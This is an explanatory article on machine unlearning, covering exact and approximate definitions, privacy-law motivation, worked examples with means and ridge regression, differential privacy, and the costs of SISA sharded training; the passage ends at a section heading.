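# Exact machine unlearning: provable removal of specific training data, and the need to find that data first

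## What it means to delete data from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the effect of particular training data from a trained model. The need usually arises when someone asks for their data to be deleted. Suppose a company uses the medical records of 10,000 patients to train a model that diagnoses a disease, and one patient asks the company to delete her record. The company can erase the record and its backups, but this doesn't change the model, which will give the same answers as before.

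In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) reproduced an email that one of them had received from the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people. The email said that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted anyone to use their data. By then, researchers had trained thousands of machine-learning models on the Biobank's records. They could easily delete a few rows from a spreadsheet, but it was much less clear what they should do about the models.

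### Why erasing the file leaves the model unchanged

A model of this sort is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters (or weights, in a neural network). Training sets these numbers. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure for neural networks. The training algorithm gives every weight a random starting value, draws an example from the training data and measures how far the model's prediction is from the correct answer. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with another example. When training stops, the company keeps the weights. The model then calculates each diagnosis from the new patient's data and those weights. Deleting the training records has no effect on these diagnoses because the calculation doesn't use them.

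The patient's record remains in the model only as whatever it contributed to the weights. Her record has its own row in a database, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that there is no way to locate a specific training example among a model's parameters and remove it.

The company generally can't delete a record by subtracting the change it made to the model, because that change also affected later training steps. For example, a model might have a single parameter *w* that starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each record in turn. Training on the records 4, 10 and 2 moves *w* to 2, then 6, then 4. If the owner of the record 10 asks for deletion, subtracting the 4 that her record added gives 0, but training on 4 and 2 alone gives 2. The subtraction fails because the last step depended on where her record had left *w*. That dependence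 is easy to trace and correct for with one parameter and three records. It is much harder in a large neural network, which has billions of weights and where each training step depends on all the steps before it.

Bourtoule and colleagues give the incremental nature of training as one of the main reasons unlearning is hard. They also point out that researchers have only a limited understanding of how a single example affects a deep network's weights. Techniques that trace a prediction back to training data require a lot of computation and do not readily show an example's effect on the weights themselves.

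Randomness in training adds to the difficulty. The starting weights are random, and so are the grouping of examples into small batches (of 32, say) and the order of those batches. Processors working in parallel may also finish in an unpredictable order. Many different settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well, so training can end at any of them. If the company ran its training program twice on the same 10,000 records, it would ordinarily get two different sets of weights.

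Training without her record could therefore produce a range of models, some more likely than others, so the company has no single correct "model without her record" to aim for. Comparing weights also can't establish whether a model used her record because, as Bourtoule and colleagues note, training on the same data can produce different parameters, and training on different data can produce the same ones.

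### Retraining from scratch, and the alternatives

The *forget set* is the training examples named for removal, and the *retain set* is the rest of the training data. In the patient's case, the forget set is her record and the retain set is the other 9,999 records. *Retraining from scratch* means discarding the model and running the same training procedure on the retain set alone. The new weights don't depend on her record, so nobody has to know what it contributed to the old ones.

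Retraining a model without the deleted data is expensive. Ginart and colleagues observed in 2019 that training a large model could take weeks and a great deal of electricity, and models have grown enormously since. Bogen and colleagues add that thousands of people might ask for deletion, and each request would require a new training run unless the company saved them up and retrained periodically. According to Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, companies that have deployed a model often no longer have complete access to its training data, so they cannot retrain it faithfully. A company could also delete the model without replacing it. But the model was also trained on the data of thousands of other people, and Bogen and colleagues think that destroying it over one person's request would be an extreme reading of the law.

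Most research on unlearning therefore looks for something cheaper than retraining, and the results differ a good deal in what they promise.

*Exact unlearning* is a procedure whose output has the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch without the forget set, meaning that it can produce the same models with the same probabilities. Retraining from scratch meets this standard trivially, and the interesting methods meet it with less computation. In *Teaching Machines to Unlearn*, Choquette-Choo, Chandrasekaran and Papernot justify this strict standard by arguing that any difference between the two distributions must come from some remaining influence of the deleted data.

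*Approximate unlearning* aims to come close to that distribution. Typically an engineer keeps the existing model and adjusts its weights. Some methods have a proven bound on the remaining distance, while others are supported only by test results. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, describe exact unlearning as "rarely attainable for large-scale models", which is why most of the literature on such models settles for approximation.

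*Suppression* instead aims to stop a model from producing certain outputs, whether or not the data still influences the model. If the company had trained a chatbot on its medical records, it could train the chatbot further to decline questions about this patient, or it could block her name with a filter between the chatbot and its users, which would leave the model's weights unchanged. Suppression takes little compute and may be enough in some situations, but it tends to be brittle. Yoon and colleagues collect studies in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten content by paraphrasing the question, asking in another language, training the model a little more, or storing its weights at lower numerical precision.

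Suppression can also hide more than deletion would remove. A chatbot retrained without the patient's record might still give a partly correct answer about her, because the retain set contains related information. A chatbot that refuses every question about her behaves differently from the retrained one, so its refusals are poor evidence of deletion.

### Where the idea came from

The term "machine unlearning" goes back to Cao and Yang's 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They wanted systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly". By lineage they meant the data's copies, the computations that use it, and everything those computations produce. A photograph ends up in backups and resized versions. A log of clicks feeds into statistics, the statistics into a model, and the model's predictions into further data. Deletion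 tools at the time dealt with the raw file and largely ignored the rest. Cao and Yang wanted a system to run as if the deleted data had never existed.

Cao and Yang proposed judging systems that delete training data on completeness (how fully the data and its lineage are gone) and timeliness (how fast they are removed). Retraining removes data thoroughly but slowly. Retraining Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, to remove one bad sample from a Huawei data set took more than a day, and an attacker could exploit the detector in the meantime. Cao and Yang's method could do the same job in under a second for learning algorithms of a suitable form.

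One of their reasons was privacy. They cited an attack on LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing site, in which researchers watched how the site's recommendations changed and inferred six purchases per user, with 90% accuracy, for over a million users. They were equally concerned with security, since attackers can plant false examples in the training data of a spam filter or a malware detector. They also wanted to make everyday systems less annoying. A member of their laboratory had lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The lab member's phone then kept sending him news of the show, even after he had deleted the search.

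In all of these cases, somebody can identify the data to be deleted. The laboratory member knew which search to delete. The security case is less straightforward, and Cao and Yang's account of it begins after the operator has identified the planted examples. Finding those examples is a separate problem, which causes much of the later difficulty with unlearning.

Privacy law soon became the main motive for unlearning. Cao and Yang had already pointed to a ruling by the European Union's highest court, under which Google had removed 171,183 links from its search results by October 2014. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers commonly took that right to extend to models trained on the data, though lawyers still dispute this. Ginart and colleagues and Bourtoule and colleagues both took the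 right to erasure as their starting point, and Bourtoule and colleagues set the security problem aside. The operator of a poisoned spam filter only needs the filter to work again, which may not require removing every trace of the planted examples. A person who has asked for erasure could reasonably want every trace of their data removed, and the exact standard was developed for that case.

### How the word widened

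Generative models changed what people wanted from unlearning. A classifier that sorts pictures into dogs and cats can only answer "dog" or "cat", but a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, can produce almost any text, including text its owner doesn't want. Bogen and colleagues describe how the goal grew from removing the influence of training data to controlling what a model outputs. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) lists papers that apply the word "unlearning" to toxic language, biases, knowledge useful for building weapons, artistic styles, hidden triggers planted by attackers, and copyrighted books.

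The best-known copyright case is Eldan and Russinovich (2023), *Who's Harry Potter?*, an attempt to make a language model forget J.K. Rowling's novels. Before unlearning, the model answered the title question by naming the protagonist of Rowling's fantasy series. Afterwards, it described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and listed his two best friends as a talking cat and a dragon. A model trained without the books might give similar answers, but answers to a set of prompts cannot show that the books no longer influence the weights. Eldan and Russinovich themselves classed the work as approximate unlearning. A 2024 reply, *The Boy Who Survived*, was subtitled "Removing Harry Potter from an LLM is harder than reported".

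Unlearning of dangerous knowledge is tied even less closely to particular training data. A common test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security. Researchers apply an unlearning method and count it a success if the model then answers fewer of these questions correctly. The scoring uses neither a forget set nor a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues found the same drift in the use of TOFU, a language-model test that started out stricter. TOFU compares the treated model with one retrained without the forget set, but several later papers omitted that comparison and treated failure to reproduce the answers as success, so a model that refuses every question would score very well.

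Yoon and colleagues conclude that researchers should reserve the word "unlearning" for the removal of a precisely specified forget set, judged against retraining, and call the rest by other names. Alkhatib and colleagues want the field to move in the opposite direction. They compare a model that never trained on a person's data but may still reveal private facts about her with a model that did train on the data but has a statistical guarantee that it will not reveal them, and they prefer the second. That seems sensible for someone worried about exposure. It does less for the patient who has withdrawn her consent, because she objects to the company using her record, and a guarantee about outputs does not end that use.

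Anyone who claims to have deleted data from a model must therefore show that the removal was complete and that they removed the right data. Exact unlearning, if carried out correctly, removes all of the forget set's influence, but it doesn't ensure that the set contains the right data, because a person must supply the set before the procedure can begin. Finding the patient's data may only require a search for her name. But Yoon and colleagues also consider the request "forget Stephen King", where someone must first decide whether to include his novels, the facts of his life, quotations from him, and discussion of the film adaptations.

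## What exact unlearning guarantees

Exact unlearning has to match retraining from scratch, and researchers state that requirement as an equation. Ginart and colleagues gave an early version for deleting one record at a time, and Yoon and colleagues state it for forget sets of any size. A procedure *U* performs exact unlearning for a training algorithm *A* if, for every dataset *D* and every forget set *S* taken from *D*,

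*U*(*A*(*D*), *S*, *D*) has the same distribution as *A*(*D* ∖ *S*).

In the earlier example, *D* is the 10,000 patient records, *S* is the one record that the patient wants deleted, and *D* ∖ *S* is the retain set of 9,999. *A* is the training algorithm with all its random choices, and *A*(*D*) is the model it produces from *D*. The unlearning procedure *U* takes the trained model, the forget set and the original data, and returns a new model. "The same distribution" means that, for any collection *R* of possible models, *U* is exactly as likely as retraining to return a model in *R*:

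Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *S*, *D*) ∈ *R*] = Pr[*A*(*D* ∖ *S*) ∈ *R*].

These probabilities come from the random choices in training and unlearning, with the data held fixed. The equality must hold for every dataset and every forget set, so a company can't establish it by testing a few deletions. It requires a proof based on how the procedure works.

### A model without randomness

Suppose the model is the average of its training records. If the records are 30, 40 and 80, the model is 50. If the company also stores the sum (150) and the count (3), it can delete the 80 by subtracting 80 from the sum and 1 from the count. That leaves a sum of 70 and a count of 2, so the new average is 35. Retraining from scratch on 30 and 40 also gives 35. Because this algorithm makes no random choices, unlearning and retraining each produce a single model with probability 1, and the definition only requires those two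 models to be equal. They are equal for any set of records, because the amount each record adds to the sum doesn't depend on the others.

The company must also update the stored sum and count. Ginart and colleagues call these quantities metadata and count them as part of the model. If the company published the new mean but left the old sum on file, anyone with access to the file could subtract the new sum, 70, from the old sum, 150, and recover the deleted record.

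The mean also shows why *U* may need the original data. The records 20 and 80 have a mean of 50 as well, but deleting 80 from them leaves a mean of 20 instead of 35. The number 50 and a request to delete 80 are therefore not enough to determine the new mean.

In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) study unlearning procedures that receive only the model and the forget set. In one example, an algorithm learns a cut-off by returning the lowest positive reading in its training data. Positive readings of 5 and 7 give a cut-off of 5, and so do positive readings of 5 and 100. After the 5 is deleted, the right cut-off is 7 in the first case and 100 in the second, but the procedure receives the same model and forget set in both. For some standard algorithms, they prove that no such procedure can stay within any fixed distance of retraining across all datasets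 while remaining useful.

A model could avoid this problem by storing more about its training data. When *n* records come from *N* possible values, the ordinary cut-off carries about log(*N*/*n*) bits of information about the dataset. To support the deletion of up to *m* records, the model would have to store on the order of *m* times as much. This creates a privacy problem, because either the model stores more about everyone in the training data or the company keeps the data to process later requests.

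### A model with randomness

Suppose retraining on the retain set produces model X half the time and model Y half the time. A procedure that always returns X is not exact, even though retraining could easily have produced X.

The choice between X and Y may carry information about the deleted record. A procedure could return X whenever the deleted patient had the disease and Y whenever she didn't. Either output would be a possible retrained model, but it would also disclose her diagnosis. The definition rules this out. For a given retain set, the distribution of retrained models doesn't depend on what the deleted record contained, so the distribution of *U*'s output can't depend on it either.

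The definition constrains only the probabilities of the possible results, so a method can be exact while using less computation than retraining. For example, if retraining without the deleted data would produce model X or model Y with equal probability, a procedure that tossed a fair coin to choose between them would be exact, even though it did no training.

Training a method to match individual retrained models is not enough to make unlearning exact. *Learning to Unlearn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to predict the weights that retraining would give, penalising it for the squared distance from the weights of retrained models. The paper aims for weights close to those of a retrained model and doesn't claim exactness. If retraining produces either model X or model Y with equal probability, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average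 of their weights, which is a model that retraining never produces.

### Exact and approximate guarantees side by side

The most common approximate guarantee is (ε, δ)-unlearning, which borrows its form from differential privacy, a standard for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person. Triantafillou and colleagues give the version by Neel and others. For every dataset *D*, forget set *S* and collection of models *R*, it requires both

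Pr[*A*(*D* ∖ *S*) ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *S*, *D*) ∈ *R*] + δ

and

Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *S*, *D*) ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D* ∖ *S*) ∈ *R*] + δ.

The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. With ε = 0.1, for instance, neither can exceed the other by more than about 10.5%, apart from a small allowance of δ. If ε and δ are both 0, then e^ε is 1 and neither probability can exceed the other at all, so they are equal for every *R*, which is exact unlearning.

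A procedure that returns X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time satisfies both inequalities with δ = 0 and ε = ln 1.25, or about 0.22, because retraining returns Y 1.25 times as often as the procedure does. The procedure that always returns X needs a δ of at least one half, however large ε is, because retraining returns Y half the time and any multiple of the procedure's probability of returning Y is 0.

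That procedure also shows why both inequalities are needed. With e^ε = 2 and δ = 0, it satisfies the lower inequality but fails the upper one. Ginart and colleagues sketched their own relaxation with only the lower inequality, and pointed out that, as a result, anyone who saw a model that the procedure could never return would know that the company had retrained from scratch.

Some researchers compare *U*'s output with what *U* returns when the company trains on the retain set and then makes an empty deletion request, rather than with plain retraining. This lets *U* add random noise in both cases, which is useful when *A* is deterministic. But Radić and colleagues note that a procedure can pass this test by ignoring its inputs and always drawing from the same distribution. They rule this out by also requiring that an empty request leave the model nearly unchanged. The exact definition doesn't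 have this problem, since a procedure that ignores the data can't match retraining on every dataset unless the training algorithm ignores the data too.

A large ε can permit results that few people would call deletion. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, 2026) studies problems in which training has a single best answer, such as estimating an average. Its algorithm satisfies the alternative version of the definition with δ = 0. When ε is much larger than the number of parameters *d*, the algorithm nearly always returns a model close to the one trained on all the data, including the deleted records. The algorithm still satisfies the definition because, when run on the retain set alone, it also has a tiny probability of returning such a model.

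Regehr and colleagues also show that retraining from scratch is close to the most accurate method until ε reaches roughly *d*. At that point, e^ε is so large that the guarantee means little, even for a model with a few dozen parameters. For these problems, approximate unlearning at any meaningful ε can't be much more accurate than retraining, so the reason to use it is to save computation. It is unknown whether this also holds for large neural networks, because their training doesn't have a single best solution.

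### What the definition leaves out

Like the chatbot retrained without the patient's record, an exactly unlearned model may still give correct answers about the deleted examples and keep facts that other data support. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a model that classifies shapes. The forget set contains one star and two circles. Many other circles but few other stars remain in the training data, so the retrained model still recognises the deleted circles but misclassifies the deleted star.

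The same goes for skills. Yoon and colleagues describe a language model trained on mathematical reasoning that its developer had no right to use. This training may have made the model better at mathematics in general. After exact unlearning, the model should be as good at mathematics as one retrained on the remaining data, even if that means it loses none of its ability.

An exactly unlearned model isn't necessarily safe either. If training on the retain set produces a model that insults people or explains how to make a poison, exact unlearning produces a model that does the same. It also doesn't protect the people whose data remain. Ginart and colleagues point out that an algorithm that published its whole training set could support exact deletion. After a request, it would publish the set again without the deleted record, leaving everyone else's records public.

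### How much a deletion changes

Some records matter much more to a model than others. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman proposed a way to measure this for models that assign labels. For a record with input *x* and label *y*, the memorisation score is

mem = Pr[*f*(*x*) = *y*, with *f* trained on *D*] − Pr[*f*(*x*) = *y*, with *f* trained on *D* without the record].

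The second probability is also the accuracy of an exactly unlearned model on the deleted record, so the score is how much a model's accuracy on a record drops when that record is exactly unlearned.

Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair". Suppose that 95% of the models trained on it classify it as a chair, and 1% of those trained without it do. Its score is the difference, 0.94, and after exact deletion the model would almost certainly stop classifying it as a chair. An ordinary, correctly labelled photograph of a cat might be classified as a cat by 99% of the models trained on it and 98% of those trained without it. Its score is 0.01, and the model would still classify it as a cat after the deletion.

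Calculating the scores directly would take a lot of computation, because each record needs its own set of models trained without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that a dataset of 50,000 examples would need millions of training runs. They instead trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data. For each image, they compared the models trained on it with those that weren't.

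On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Images scoring near 0 included clearly typical ones, while those near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. High scores were much rarer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with many similar examples of each digit. These figures come from image classifiers, and Feldman's formula assumes labelled records. Triantafillou and colleagues mention a more general version for language models.

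Deleting a record can also change what the model predicts about other records. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image strongly affected the model's accuracy on a particular test image. When they retrained without the training images in these pairs, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5% on the whole test set and from 72.1% to 45.4% on the affected test images. In a medical model, the record of one patient with a rare condition may be the reason the model recognises it in somebody else. If that patient asks for deletion, an exact procedure removes this benefit too.

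Triantafillou and colleagues observe that when every record in the forget set has a low score, leaving the model unchanged comes close to retraining. It usually isn't exact, because the score concerns the prediction on one input, while the definition covers the whole model. But exact unlearning sometimes requires no change to the model. If the company adds a fourth record of 50 to 30, 40 and 80, the mean stays at 50, and deleting that record doesn't change it either. The company only has to reduce the stored sum from 200 to 150 and the count from 4 to 3.

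### Duplicates, tuning and saved copies

Two nearly identical records can both score low even if the model has memorised them, because if either one is deleted, the model still learns the same thing from the other. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this weakness of the score.

The retain set may still contain a copy of the data that someone wants removed. Suppose a company received a patient's record from two hospitals, and the forget set lists only one copy. An exact procedure will produce a model trained on the other copy. This fully meets the definition of exact unlearning but does almost nothing for the patient. To solve the problem, someone has to know about both copies and list them both in the forget set.

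The definition holds the training algorithm *A* fixed, but developers often use their data to choose it. For example, they try several learning rates (the size of each training step) and keep the one that works best. If the patient's record affected which rate they chose, retraining with the same rate still satisfies the definition, but the rate itself retains a trace of her record. The company could avoid this by treating the search for a learning rate as part of *A*. Retraining would then include repeating the search on the retain set, and an exact procedure would have to match the result. This standard is stricter and requires more computation, so a claim of exact unlearning should state which steps *A* includes.

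Deleting a record also changes the size of the dataset, which can affect whether the result matches retraining. Ginart and colleagues' clustering method, which sorts records into groups of similar ones, first divides the data into parts at random. If the number of parts were the square root of the number of records, rounded up, 10,001 records would be divided into 101 parts, but retraining after one deletion would use 100. A procedure that kept the old division would no longer match retraining. They therefore round the number of parts to the nearest power of two. Both 101 and 100 become 128, so a deletion rarely changes the number of parts.

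The same method is exact only if the person choosing what to delete doesn't know how the data were divided. Ginart and colleagues describe an attacker who can see the parts and always deletes records from the first one. That part ends up smaller than it would tend to be in a fresh random division, so the distributions are no longer equal. They call a procedure robust if it remains exact even when the person choosing the deletions has seen the model and its metadata. This could matter even without an attacker, because people may ask for deletion after seeing what a model produces about them.

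An exact unlearning guarantee also depends on whether saved copies count as part of the output of *U*. Developers of large models usually save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state during training. Any checkpoint saved after the model trained on the patient's record may carry the record's influence, even if the company later removes that influence from the final model. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes two standards that Neel and colleagues set out for approximate unlearning. "Perfect" unlearning applies the bound to everything the algorithm keeps internally, and the weaker standard applies it only to the models it outputs. The same choice arises for exact unlearning, where a company that met only the weaker standard could release a model without the record's influence and keep the old checkpoints.

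Storage can also preserve signs of a deleted record. For example, an ordinary database might leave a gap where the record used to be. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) therefore combines Ginart and colleagues' definition with history-independent data structures, whose stored bits depend only on their current contents.

Running *U* on the original model does not change any models derived from it, such as a smaller model the company trained to imitate its answers or a copy adapted for another hospital. Cao and Yang's notion of lineage would include these models, but the formal guarantee covers them only if the company counts the steps that produced them as part of *A* and has *U* update them too.

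### Differential privacy

Differential privacy can make deletion look almost free. A training algorithm *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by the presence of one record,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *R*] + δ

for every collection of models *R*. Developers usually achieve this by adding carefully measured noise during training.

Let *D*′ be *D* without the patient's record, and let *U* return the existing model unchanged. The condition holds with *D* and *D*′ in either order, which gives the same two inequalities that define (ε, δ)-unlearning. The company can therefore satisfy the approximate guarantee for one deletion without changing the model, because training had already limited the effect of every record.

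Leaving a differentially private model unchanged after a deletion request is not exact unlearning. For the unchanged model to be exact for every possible deletion, ε and δ would both have to be 0, so removing one record could never change the distribution of models. Any dataset can be turned into any other by removing and adding records one at a time, so the distribution would be the same for all datasets, and the algorithm would have learned nothing from its data. A private model that has learned something useful still depends slightly on individual records, and exact unlearning would have to remove that dependence.

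The guarantee also weakens as deletions accumulate. With δ = 0, a bound of ε for one record becomes *m*ε for *m* records. If ε is 0.1, the ratio between the two probabilities can be at most 1.105 after one deletion, but up to e^10, or about 22,000, after 100. The company could plan for 100 deletions by training with ε = 0.001, but this requires far more noise and makes the model less accurate. As Ginart and colleagues note, it also has to choose how many deletions to plan for before training, when it doesn't know how many people will ask.

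A model's deletion capacity is the number of deletions it can handle before its accuracy suffers. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) derives tight limits on the deletion capacity of methods based on differential privacy. According to Regehr and colleagues, the main handicap of these methods is that private training must hide every possible deletion in advance, whereas an unlearning procedure is given the records to remove. In the problems they study, preparing for *m* deletions through privacy adds about (*d*/ε)² times as much error as retraining after the deletions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With *d* = 100 parameters and ε = 1, that is 10,000 times as much.

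## How exact unlearning is carried out

Retraining from scratch is exact by definition. It requires the company to have the rest of the training data, the original training code and settings, and enough computing power to repeat the training. To honour future requests this way, the company has to keep the other patients' records for as long as it uses the model.

The guarantee also depends on where the company starts retraining. Developers usually pretrain a language model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. They or someone else may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own notes can delete a note by going back to the downloaded model and repeating the fine-tuning without that note. But if the same text was also on a web page in the pretraining data, that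 copy still influences the model.

Exact methods that take less computation than full retraining require the developer to arrange training in advance so that each record affects only a small part of the computation. To remove a record, the developer repeats or discards only that part. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) point out that such a method can't remove data from a model already pretrained in the ordinary way.

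### Deleting by subtraction

Some models can be calculated from just a few totals of their training data, as the average of the records was. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes Cao and Yang's method as a generalisation of this idea. The method rewrites a learning algorithm to use a small number of sums instead of the individual records. To delete a record, the company subtracts that record's terms from the sums and recalculates the model.

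Linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of measurements, has this form. With one measurement *x*, the prediction is *wx*. Ridge regression chooses the weight *w* that minimises the squared errors plus a penalty λ*w*², which discourages large weights. The best weight is

*w* = Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + λ),

where *y* is the correct answer for each record. Suppose λ is 1 and the records (*x*, *y*) are (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 8). Then Σ*xy* is 30 and Σ*x*² is 14, so *w* is 30/15 = 2. To delete the last record, the company subtracts 24 from the first sum and 9 from the second. The new weight is 6/6 = 1, which is also the result of training on the other two records alone.

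The same method works with many measurements. If the matrix **X** has one row for each record and **y** lists the correct answers, the weights are

**w** = (**X**ᵀ**X** + λ**I**)⁻¹**X**ᵀ**y**.

To delete a record with measurements **x** and answer *y*, the company subtracts **xx**ᵀ from **X**ᵀ**X** and *y***x** from **X**ᵀ**y**. With 10,000 records of 50 measurements each, calculating **X**ᵀ**X** from scratch takes about 25 million multiplications, while the subtraction needs about 2,500. The company then solves 50 equations for the new weights, which takes little time. The same method works for ordinary linear regression, where λ is 0, as long as the remaining records still determine unique weights.

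This deletion covers all of training if the sums account for every use of the data. If the company first rescaled each measurement by its average across all patients, deleting one patient changes that average, so the company has to correct for that too.

Subtraction works here because each record's terms are fixed before training begins. Neural networks don't have this property, since each training step depends on the ones before it. Bourtoule and colleagues report that Cao and Yang's approach can end up arbitrarily far from the right answer in this setting unless training takes only a few steps, and they knew of no efficient way to rewrite the training of complex networks in the form it requires.

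### Splitting the data with SISA

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that does work for neural networks, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. Suppose the company divides its 10,000 patient records at random into 20 shards of 500 and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange no information during training, so a record can affect only one of them. When the patient asks for deletion, the company retrains her shard's model on the remaining 499 records and keeps the other 19 models unchanged. Retraining a single large model would have used 9,999 records. Since training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of records, the deletion is about 20 times as fast.

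The company can also save work within a shard. It splits the 500 records into 5 slices of 100 and trains the model in stages, first on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on up to all five. It saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. If the patient's record is in slice 4, the company goes back to the checkpoint from the end of stage 3 and repeats only stages 4 and 5.

If every stage makes the same number of passes through its data, the five stages take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of work, or 15 in total. Repeating the last two takes 9. Averaged over the five slices that could contain the record, a deletion takes 11 units. Using more slices helps only a little, because the last stages use the most data and the company nearly always has to repeat them. For a single request, the average speed-up from slicing can't exceed a factor of 1.5. Slicing also requires storing checkpoints, and 20 shards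 with 5 slices each produce 100 of them.

To diagnose a new patient, the company runs all 20 models and either takes the most common answer or averages the probabilities they assign to each diagnosis. The rule for combining the answers should not depend on the training data, or it may need unlearning too. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training another model to decide which of the 20 to trust, but the gain in accuracy was too small to justify retraining it after deletions.

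SISA is exact relative to its own training procedure. After a deletion, the company's set of 20 models has the same distribution as if the company had run SISA on the retain set. These models may be less accurate than a single model trained on the whole retain set.

Dividing the records into shards is also part of the procedure. If the company assigns each record to a shard independently at random, removing one record doesn't affect where the others go. Making the shards equal in size can cause the same problem as the random parts in Ginart and colleagues' clustering method. After two deletions from one shard, that shard has 498 records and the others have 500, but an even division of 9,998 records would never produce a shard of 498. The guarantee also assumes that people's deletion requests don't depend on what earlier versions of the model produced.

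### Speed and accuracy

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each, comparing it with retraining one model after each batch of requests. On Purchase, a dataset of 250,000 shopping records, SISA handled 8 deletion requests 4.63 times as fast as retraining. It was 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on SVHN, a set of about 600,000 photographs of house numbers, and 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests on ImageNet.

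SISA lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on Purchase and SVHN. On ImageNet, it lost 19.45 points of top-5 accuracy, which measures how often the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. ImageNet has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, so dividing it into 20 shards leaves each model with about 64 images per class. On SVHN, which has 10 classes, each model trains on about 3,000 images per class.

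Starting from a pretrained model reduces the loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment, Bourtoule and colleagues adapted a model trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-100 using SISA with 10 shards. Top-5 accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's best guess, fell by about four. But the guarantee then covers only the CIFAR-100 images. To delete an ImageNet photograph, the developer would have to retrain the starting model and then everything built on it.

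### What many requests cost

SISA saves much less work when many people ask for deletion at once. With *S* equally likely shards, a request misses a particular shard with probability 1 − 1/*S*, and *K* independent requests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*. The expected number of shards that need retraining is therefore

*S*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*).

For 20 shards, this gives the following figures. The last column compares the work with one complete retraining and leaves out any saving from slicing.

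| Deletion requests | Expected shards to retrain | Approximate speed-up |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 19.1 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 1.01 |

The three speed-ups in the experiments probably differ mostly for this reason. Each test deleted about 0.003% of the dataset, so larger datasets had more requests. By the formula, sharding alone would give speed-ups of about 3.0 for Purchase, 1.7 for SVHN and 1.2 for ImageNet. Bourtoule and colleagues conclude that the advantage of sharding disappears once the number of requests exceeds about three times the number of shards.

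If the company instead handles each request as it arrives, every deletion requires retraining only one shard, which takes about a twentieth of the compute needed to retrain the complete model. But 100 separate deletions then take as much compute as five complete retrainings. Handling them as a batch never takes more than one complete retraining, but it makes people wait longer for their data to be removed.

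One person's records can also be spread across many shards. If a patient has 20 records scattered at random, deleting them would affect about 13 of the 20 shards on average. The company can avoid this by putting all of a patient's records in the same shard, but it has to know in advance which records are hers.

Bourtoule and colleagues argue that real demand is low enough for SISA to be useful, citing figures from Google suggesting about one deletion request per million records. However, the saving depends on the number of requests per shard. In a dataset of a billion records, that rate would produce 1,000 requests, and handling them together would almost certainly affect all 20 shards. The company would need more than 300 shards to save much. A dataset of that size might support that many shards, but only if each still had enough examples of everything the models need to learn.

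A company that knows who is likely to request deletion can also put those people's records into a few small shards, so that the other shards rarely need retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company operating in three countries with different rates of deletion requests. Grouping the records by their probability of deletion reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy on SVHN fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. Choquette-Choo and colleagues worry about fairness, because the people most likely to request deletion could belong to marginalised groups, and the models should still work well for them.

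Grouping training data can also weaken the exact guarantee. Kuo and colleagues object to methods that cluster similar records, because removing one person's data could change the clusters and require retraining everything. Bourtoule and colleagues' grouping method has the same problem in principle. It fills each shard up to a limit on expected deletion requests, so removing one person's data from an early shard can shift the boundaries of all the later ones.

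### Switching off parts of a fine-tuned model

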